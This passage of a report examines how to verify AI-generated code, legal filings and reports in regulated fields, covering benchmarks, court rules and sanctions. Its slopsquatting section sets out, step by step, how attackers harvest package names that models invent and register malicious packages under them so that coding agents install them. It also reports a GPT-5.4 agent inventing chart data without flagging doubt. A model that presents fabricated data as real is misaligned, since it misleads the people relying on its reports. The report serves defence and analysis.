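The test on the last line fails because the function reports only totals above 10,000, so the developer learns of the mistake at once.

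The most troublesome errors pass the tests. In this version, the model has misread the rule and checks each deposit separately:

```python
def must_report(deposits):
    return any(d >= 10_000 for d in deposits)

assert must_report([10_000])       # passes
assert not must_report([3_000])    # passes
```

A customer who makes two deposits of 6,000 now goes unreported. A test with two deposits would have revealed the error, but whoever wrote the tests either did not think of that case or misread the rule in the same way.

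*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that models hallucinate more on private code, which they have seen little of in training. A bank's in-house software is a typical example.

### How often models invent packages

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installing a package takes one command, and anyone with an email address can upload one.

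*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented packages. The researchers used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half the programming tasks came from questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers collected install commands and asked the model, as a developer with a failing program might. They counted a package as invented if the package registries did not list its name.

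The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models.

Krishna and colleagues used a different measure, the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. They tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust, and found rates from 0.22% to 46.15%. In all three languages, models specialised in code had about twice the average rate of general models. Size may explain part of this gap, because larger models invented fewer packages, and three of the five general models were large, compared with one of the six specialised ones.

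Both studies tested models that are now old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the first study's questions in April 2026 with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, so leading commercial models seem to have improved little on this measure. DeepSeek's rate of 4.8% shows that the best open models have caught up with commercial ones.

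The comparison across the two years is rough. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements in the answers, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the model for them. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them.

Counting invented packages is prone to error. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but many of the names counted as invented were correct, because in Python the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package. For example, the module cv2 comes from the package opencv-python. Removing such cases and checking the other names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

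The ranking also depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package, 5.0%, but the lowest per answer, with an invented package in 2.2% of its answers. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions, and those answers could not contain an invented package. Among answers with code, its rate was about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. HalluHard's coding rates were several times higher, but they also include invented functions.

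Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39% of the packages named by a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters did not exist, and in Rust the figure was 49%. Larger versions of the models in that study had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower. Krishna and colleagues point out that when firms run a small model on their own machines to keep their code confidential, they can increase their risk from invented packages.

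### When someone registers the invented name

An invented package name goes from a nuisance to a security risk if an attacker registers it. An attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the package names they invent, and upload malicious packages under those names. When a developer asks a similar question and the model invents the same name, the install command works and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

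In the password example, the attacker could publish a securehashlib that hashes passwords correctly but also sends them to the attacker. Installation would no longer fail, and the program would run normally and pass its tests, so nothing in the usual process would reveal the error.

The attack works only if a model repeats an invented package name, because a name it invents only once will never bring the attacker a victim. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeating the prompts.

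Different models can invent the same package names. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models had produced, so a single malicious package uploaded under one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Just over half of these names differ by one character from the name of a real package. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160, and uploading a package is free.

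By November, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them in April 2026. At least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

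Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. Publication had no visible effect, but the comparison was small and could only have detected a rise from about 1% of names to about 10%.

A simple defence is to look up each package name before installing it. The coding assistant in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) does this automatically. If it finds an invented package, it asks the model again with more randomness, and after several failures it passes the task to another model. More randomness can stop the model repeating a mistake, but Spracklen and colleagues found that high randomness also makes models invent more packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing its answer.

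Checking whether a package exists no longer catches an invented name once an attacker has registered it. A firm is safer if it allows installation only from its own list of approved packages. Reading the code before accepting it is less reliable. In an example from tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), the reviewer sees 400 lines of working code that pass the automated checks, and only one of those lines adds the new package.

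Churilov did not test coding agents, which install packages, run their code and correct it without waiting for a person. Such an agent should leave fewer invented package names in the finished program, because it tries something else when an installation fails. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent runs the malicious code before anyone has looked at it.

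### What passing the tests shows

Agents have become very good at fixing errors that tests can find. The usual measure is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether it broke anything else.

In early 2025, the best models solved about half of these problems. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which took the figure from the independent leaderboard vals.ai. On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The payments company Stripe said that Fable 5 finished in one day a migration that would have taken a team more than two months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and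 Mythos 5*.

A score of 95% is close to the maximum, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a higher estimate. Engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and therefore rejected correct solutions.

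A model that solves 95% fails only 25 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of those 82. One likely reason is memorization. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions, which are public and were evidently in the training data. In one case, GPT-5.2 reproduced the name of a setting from the project's release notes that the problem didn't mention. The score therefore probably exaggerates how well models would do on a firm's private code.

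For compliance work, weak tests are a greater concern than strict ones because they let wrong code through. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Human reviewers found that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that an incomplete fix could pass, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Experienced developers wrote the code and tests for these projects, so a firm should expect gaps in its own tests too.

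### What maintainers would reject

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. The main analysis covered changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests.

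The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers still would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Half overestimates how often the code does the wrong thing, because some changes failed for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Others did not fix the problem or broke something else. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the change after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

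Newer benchmarks include maintainers' standards in the score. Cognition, an AI company that sells a coding agent, released one in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks for it and listed what they would require before accepting a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, even if it works.

In one FrontierCode task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text, so an ordinary test passes. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a log file, only the first line of each will reach the log, which could leave an incomplete record in a regulated system.

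*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results for another benchmark with and without marks for good design. The table shows Fable 5's scores on all of these tests.

| Benchmark | What counts towards the score | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Hidden tests | 95.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Hidden tests on longer tasks | 80.3% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Solving the task, without marks for design | 46.5% |
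| Senior SWE-Bench, "tasteful" | Solving the same tasks with good design | 29.1% |
| FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | Tests plus maintainers' requirements | 29.3% |

Only the two Senior SWE-Bench scores come from the same tasks, so the other differences in scores partly reflect task difficulty. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks, more than Fable 5, but only 15.9% with good design. A firm that chose a model only by the share of tasks solved would therefore pick the one whose code needs more rework.

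FrontierCode scores are also rising. Claude Opus 4.8 led on its 100 hardest tasks in June with 34.3%, and LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October, on a slightly revised version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that these figures are average quality scores rather than the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

Security flaws are another kind of error that can pass ordinary tests, which mostly check that software does what it should. A search box may find every customer a tester looks for and still let an attacker who types a database command download the whole customer list. Spracklen and colleagues cite early research in which 40% of generated code contained a well-known type of vulnerability. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports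 that a large 2025 comparison by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori found more vulnerabilities in AI-generated code than in code written by people. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, so they are better evidence that ordinary tests miss such flaws than of how common the flaws are now.

### The tritium case

Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory describe in unusual detail two errors their own agents made. Their software, TMAP8, simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials. Most designs for fusion power plants use tritium as fuel. It is scarce and seeps into the surrounding structure, so designers need to predict where it goes.

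The laboratory develops TMAP8 to NQA-1, a nuclear industry quality standard. The evidence for the software's accuracy includes a library of validation cases, each comparing a simulation with a published experiment. In spring 2026, the researchers used AI agents to add two cases.

For the first case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic. Neutrons damage the ceramic and leave defects that trap tritium. When the ceramic heats up, the defects heal and release it. In simplified form, the equation for the amount of trapped tritium, C, is

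rate of change of C = capture − escape − kC

The agent left out the last term, which represents the tritium released as defects heal. The original paper was ambiguous at this point, and the agent reproduced the omission. As a result, the simulation kept too much tritium in the ceramic and did not respond properly to the healing of defects.

The equation was valid and the program ran. Bhave and colleagues report that automated checks alone did not find the error, and that finding it took extensive testing and a human reviewer actively looking for faults. The paper had the same gap as the code, so comparing the two would not have been enough. The reviewer had to know that defects release tritium as they heal.

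The second case concerned deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin layer of oxide. The measurements were available only as a chart, so the researchers asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to convert the curves into numbers. It captured some of the trends but ignored some data points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. The researchers had to redo the work by hand.

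The researchers used those numbers to judge the simulation. If the invented points had stayed in, a correct simulation might have failed the comparison, or the researchers might have adjusted the simulation to match them. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the test data.

The agents were still useful. Both final simulations reproduced the main features of the experiments. With an agent, a developer who knew little about the particular model needed about six hours for a case similar to one that had previously taken an experienced contributor four to five days, though Bhave and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

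Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers chose tasks with known measurements so that mistakes would be easy to find, but much regulated software has no measurements to check against. The correct output of a new tax calculation, for example, depends on how someone interprets the law.

### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Standards for safety-critical software commonly require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. An inspector can then start from any requirement and find its code and test, or start from any piece of code and find the requirement it implements.

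In the deposit example, the requirement is to report customers whose deposits total 10,000 or more in a day. The record would link this requirement to the function `must_report` and to the two tests that passed. The record would be complete even though the code is wrong. A trace shows that someone has linked a requirement to a test, but a person still has to judge whether the test matches the requirement's meaning.

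A model's interpretation of the requirements matters more when it writes both the code and the tests. If it misreads one in 20 of a system's 200 requirements, it makes ten errors, and all ten pass if the tests are based on the same misreadings. If a person writes the tests and also misreads one in 20, independently of the model, both will misread the same requirement only once in 400, or an average of 0.5 times in this system.

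In practice, misreadings are not fully independent, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead anyone. The gap in the tritium paper could have misled a human programmer too, but a second reader with different knowledge might notice the problem. Bhave and colleagues raise the same concern about using similar models for code and tests, and their rules require a human reviewer other than the person responsible for the change.

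Some automatic checks can catch certain faults in model-written tests. FrontierCode runs the model's tests on the old code, where they should fail. This exposes a test that would pass whatever the code did. It would miss the misreading of the deposit rule, because the function `must_report` did not exist before the change. Both tests would fail on the old code, as they should, and pass on the new code.

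A better protection is to work out expected results from the rule before anyone sees the code. A compliance officer who cannot program can still write down, as a test case, that two deposits of 6,000 require a report. Code that misses this requirement will then fail the test.

Tracing also requires a record of how the code was written. Bhave and colleagues linked every change to a written description of its purpose and stored logs of the agents' sessions with the code. In long sessions, the agents sometimes overlooked written instructions, so the researchers recommend enforcing essential record-keeping with software the agents can't control. They also found that AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured some of the agents' decisions. An inspector who wants to know why a term is missing from an equation may therefore need the full log.

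## Who must check, and what happens when nobody does

Someone has to sign the brief, the batch record or the test report, whatever the model's error rate. Premise 3 of the barrier argument is that the rules require this accountable person to check. People often treat three separate duties as one: to be right, to take reasonable care, and to be able to show that they took it.

Suppose a lawyer turns the 40-claim memo into a brief and files it. If she checks nothing and every claim happens to be true, she has met a duty to be right but not a duty of care. If she checks every claim against a reputable database that is wrong about one of them, she has taken care but her brief still contains an error. If she checks every claim and gets them all right but keeps no notes, she cannot prove any of it to an inspector two years later.

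The minimum amount of checking depends on the duty. Under a duty to be right, only the result counts, so a claim is worth checking when the expected cost of leaving it unchecked exceeds the cost of the check. If an error costs $5,000 and a check costs $30, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.6%. A good enough model could bring the chance below that. Under a duty of care, the standard is what a competent person would do, and skipping a quick check on an important point is hard to defend however good the model is. A duty to show care also requires records. At one minute per claim, writing notes for the 40 claims in this brief takes 40 minutes, even if the model made no mistakes.

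### What courts require

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires whoever signs a civil filing to check it. The signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the filing's legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims are supported by evidence.

An honest belief that a court filing is accurate does not by itself prevent sanctions. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a publisher had accused a rival of copying false entries it had planted in its directories as traps. A judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten supposedly false entries were correct. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against the publisher because a reasonable inquiry would have revealed this. A lawyer who cites an invented case is in a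 similar position, because looking up a case takes minutes.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. It is advisory, because the states, not the ABA, discipline lawyers. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify will "necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. However, she must review the output, including the citations, before submitting anything to a court. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for lawyers' internal work than it first appears.

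Florida has moved closer to requiring that legal citations be correct. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court, in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, decided that anyone who signs a court filing also certifies that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". This is not limited "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", as the older certification that the filing has good grounds is. A careful lawyer misled by a faulty database would therefore still have made a false statement. Judges can take the lawyer's care into account, because sanctions are optional and they must hear from the lawyer first. The change took effect on 15 June and also applies to people without lawyers.

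From January 2027, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states, will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they do not comply, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, decide the appeal against them or order them to pay money.

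Some individual judges had already gone further. The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025), which one judge issued for her own cases, requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. If so, a person must have reviewed all AI-drafted language, even if someone later edited it. Yeary (2026) quotes a Texas judge's rule that a person must check such language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases".

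These differences affect how much work checking takes. A Florida lawyer can let software confirm her citations, provided the software is right. In the Tenth Circuit, a person will have to verify them even if software already has. Neither rule clearly covers the most common remaining error, a real case that does not support the sentence citing it, although a Florida court could decide that such a case is not "accurately cited".

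A uniform federal rule does not look close. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered and rejected a certification rule for AI, according to Vaquill. A federal magistrate judge in Florida has asked the committee that drafts the civil rules to consider a nationwide version of her state's rule, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal work on AI rules has slowed because of concerns about the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

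Courts can enforce existing duties without knowing what produced an error. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) recounts that the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. The court reiterated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

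### Banks, drug makers and aircraft software

Outside the courts, regulators more often ask for a tested process than for a check of every output.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out banking's standard approach to checking models in guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers test its logic, then to monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They had in mind models that produce numbers, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank can test such a model on thousands of past loans and then use its scores without rechecking each one. This approach suits a drafting assistant less well, because a paragraph has no later outcome to compare it with. The bank also remains responsible for what it files, so validating the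 assistant does not excuse a false statement in a suspicious transaction report.

Under US rules, a drug manufacturer's quality unit must review all production and control records before it releases a batch, whether a person or software wrote them. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration proposed that companies using AI to help show that a drug is safe or effective should define exactly what the model is for, then produce evidence that it is reliable enough for that use. The more the decision depends on the model, and the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence the company would need. The draft does not cover AI that only helps to write a submission, as long as it does not affect patients' safety or the reliability of the results. Medical device makers must validate the software they use in production and quality control, in proportion to the risk.

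The European Commission's July 2025 draft of Annex 22, an addition to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, would keep language models out of critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other tasks, a qualified person would have to make sure that the output is suitable. If a manufacturer tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, that person may have to review every output.

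The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. Where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must review the requirements, design and code, test the software against every requirement, and show that the tests exercise every decision in the code. Someone other than the author must do much of this work, and all of it is required whether a person or a model wrote the code.

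A developer can skip a verification step only by using a tool qualified under a companion document, DO-330. To qualify a code generator for the most critical software, its maker has to develop and test it about as rigorously as the flight software, starting from written requirements. There is no obvious way to do this for a language model, since its behaviour comes from training data and can vary between runs. A developer can still let a model draft code, but must then verify that code like any other.

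The EU AI Act applies across these fields, but most drafting of memos and reports is not high-risk under it. For systems it does class as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The Act does not generally require them to check each output, but for remote biometric identification, two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

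| Rule or guidance | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| US Rule 11 | Whatever inquiry is reasonable for the filing |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | None specified, but every cited authority must be real and accurately cited |
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Every cited authority and quotation, by a person |
| ABA Opinion 512, internal legal work | Sampling can be enough once the lawyer has tested the tool |
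| SR 11-7, banking | Independent validation of the model, then monitoring |
| Draft Annex 22, non-critical tasks | Review by a qualified person, possibly of every output |
| DO-178C, most critical software | All requirements and code, unless a qualified tool replaces a step |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight, usually without a check of each output |

Premise 3 therefore applies most clearly to court filings and critical aircraft software. In banking, it applies to the final report but not to every score used to produce that report.

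### What courts do about invented cases

The best-known sanction came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers had used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge named on an invented opinion. He found bad faith mainly in how the lawyers behaved after the court raised the problem, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

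Courts still followed the same approach in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and made their firm certify its filings for two years. The judges indicated that the penalty might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

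A lawyer who uses a specialist tool is still responsible for its errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the publisher of Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as Vaquill quotes it.

English courts have had similar cases. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. A senior crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The *Guardian*, as quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so,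 the prosecutor may never have decided to use a chatbot, and an office policy that only restricts chatbots would not have prevented the error.

Courts can also penalize the party. In the Tenth Circuit's *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), a woman representing herself lost her employment discrimination appeal because she had missed a deadline. The court added that it would otherwise have dismissed the appeal as a sanction for her misuse of generative AI. But invented citations do not always decide a case. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, even though their credibility is "in tatters". AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

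Fines alone give lawyers little financial reason to check. Vaquill downloaded Charlotin's database in October 2026 and found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. The median was $3,000. If one unchecked filing in 1,000 led to a fine of that size, the expected cost would be $3 per filing, which pays for less than a minute of a lawyer's time. The largest figure was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that rested on them, which the court called a coverup. Suspension, lost clients and public embarrassment are stronger reasons to check than fines.

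Unchecked filings also create work for people outside the firm that filed them, and the firm's net gain does not account for that work. Opponents and judges' staff have to look for cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a judge in Laredo, Texas, who wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. Another judge had to research lawyers' misconduct with AI when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that lawyers have a professional obligation to review their opponents' citations as well as their own. The legal publisher Lexis has begun to put a notice on decisions that mention unverifiable citations, so that later researchers do not mistake those citations for real authorities, according to UNC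 Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. By 23 November it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October cases, or about two thirds, partly because its court records are easier to search.

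People representing themselves account for more of the US entries in Vaquill's count than lawyers do, 885 compared with 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by early October.

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so these figures can't be used to work out a hallucination rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier count of 955 US cases involving AI hallucinations with the about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, and gets one in 41,000, or about 0.002%. Clio warns that the true figure is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only hallucinations that someone caught.

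The denominator is also too large, since many of those 40 million cases involved no AI. If a tenth of them did, and courts caught and wrote about one faulty case in ten, the rate among cases with AI would be about 0.24%, a hundred times higher. Both assumptions are invented, and equally plausible ones would give very different rates.

The database is also a poor guide to which tools are risky. It lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers. ChatGPT is named most often, but it may also be the most widely used.

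Such counts also don't all measure the same thing. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom, and had reached 100 by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, but it also counted undisclosed use of AI. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a "tear-jerking" statement. The Court of Appeal condemned this, but the problem was not an invented citation.

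Trends in the count are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had only 117 for the fourth, though that number will rise as the quarter continues and more decisions reach him. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which fits the finding that recent models rarely invent references. But the count can also fall because errors have become harder to spot. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law.

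Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". His data show that courts punish unchecked work and that experienced lawyers have submitted it too. But the data don't provide an error rate, so they cannot support premise 1.

### Withdrawn reports and a misleading chatbot

Consultants' reports rarely carry a personal certification like the one on a court filing, so the client or an outside reader may be the first to check the sources. Deloitte had to repay part of the price of its report for the Australian government on the compliance system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. An academic who knew the field noticed that some of the cited works did not exist. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, the report cost A$439,000 and attributed invented quotations to a real federal judge, whose name it misspelled.

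The same newsletter describes two withdrawals in 2026. EY withdrew a report in May after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analyst could confirm only five of its 45 citations. These counts are weak evidence of how often AI invents sources, since links break and people misattribute quotations without its help. But a basic look-up of 27 or 45 references takes an afternoon at most, and either firm could have done it before publishing.

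When a chatbot answers the public directly, no employee reads the answer first. In 2022 a customer of Air Canada asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could apply after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded him about C$650 in damages, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a company that cannot check every answer can still have a duty to test and correct its chatbot, and can owe damages if it does not do enough.

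### Whether to blame the lawyer or the tool

Some lawyers object that these cases are about careless people and have little to do with AI. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* compares a model's first draft to a junior associate's. In both cases the senior lawyer edits the draft, signs it and answers for it, and no court has made her disclose which sentences the associate wrote. On this view, special rules for AI are unnecessary because the signature already makes the right person responsible.

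This is a convincing account of legal responsibility. The Nebraska court could deal with two fictitious cases without deciding who or what had invented them.

A common argument is that a model's fluent, confident drafts make lawyers less likely to check them. An associate who cannot find a case will normally leave a gap or ask for help, because making one up would risk her job, but a model may fill the gap with a case that looks like all the others. Melendez (2026), in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, sees lawyers' fake citations as part of a broader tendency to trust AI's work instead of checking it. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found AI-related violations in filings that ranged from arguments about evidence to a motion for sanctions against the other side. He wrote that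 the filings "were trusted, but never verified". The lawyers had evidently worked this way for some time without anything in the drafts prompting them to check.

The comparison with an associate is also becoming less clear, because the associate probably uses AI too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey from summer 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates were using AI in their work, compared with 80% in 2025. A partner who checks a draft less carefully because a person wrote it may be relying on a model without knowing it.

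Court cases cannot establish how much fluency contributes, because they include only the failures. They do not show how many lawyers caught an invented case in time, or how often lawyers filed bad citations before 2022. Rodriguez (2026) lists citations to overruled decisions among the signs of a hallucination, but lawyers made that mistake long before chatbots existed. Better evidence comes from experiments on how well people spot errors when they do check.

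Who is to blame makes little difference to the barrier argument. If the remedy is for lawyers to be more diligent, they have to spend more time on verification, so the objection supports premise 3. It also implies that a firm that already checks every associate's citations would spend little extra time checking a model's.

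## What it takes to check a model's work

Premise 4 of the barrier argument is that checking a model's work takes a large share of the effort that doing the work would take. That share varies widely, because some answers are much easier to check than to find.

Factoring 8,633 by hand may take two dozen trial divisions. If a model proposes 89 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. But if a model writes "No other reporting duty applies to this transaction", a reviewer has to go through every duty that might apply, which is most of the work the client paid for.

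Some statements in compliance documents take much longer to check than others. A reviewer can compare a quoted clause with the contract in seconds, because the evidence is in one place. To check a statement that the contract has no other relevant clause, the reviewer has to read the whole contract.

### Kinds of check and their costs

The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Proofs and tests apply mainly to software.

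| Kind of check | Cost | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | About $1.22 to find each proof, almost nothing to check it | The code has a stated property in every case | A property that misstates the rule |
| Compiler and tests | Little per run, once someone has written the tests | The code behaves as the tests expect | Cases nobody tested |
| Citation look-up | Probably a minute or two by hand | The source exists | A misdescribed source |
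| Reading the source | About five minutes a claim | The source supports the claim | Omissions and later changes in the law |
| Redoing the analysis | Up to the full cost of the work | A second person reaches the same conclusion | Mistakes that both people make |

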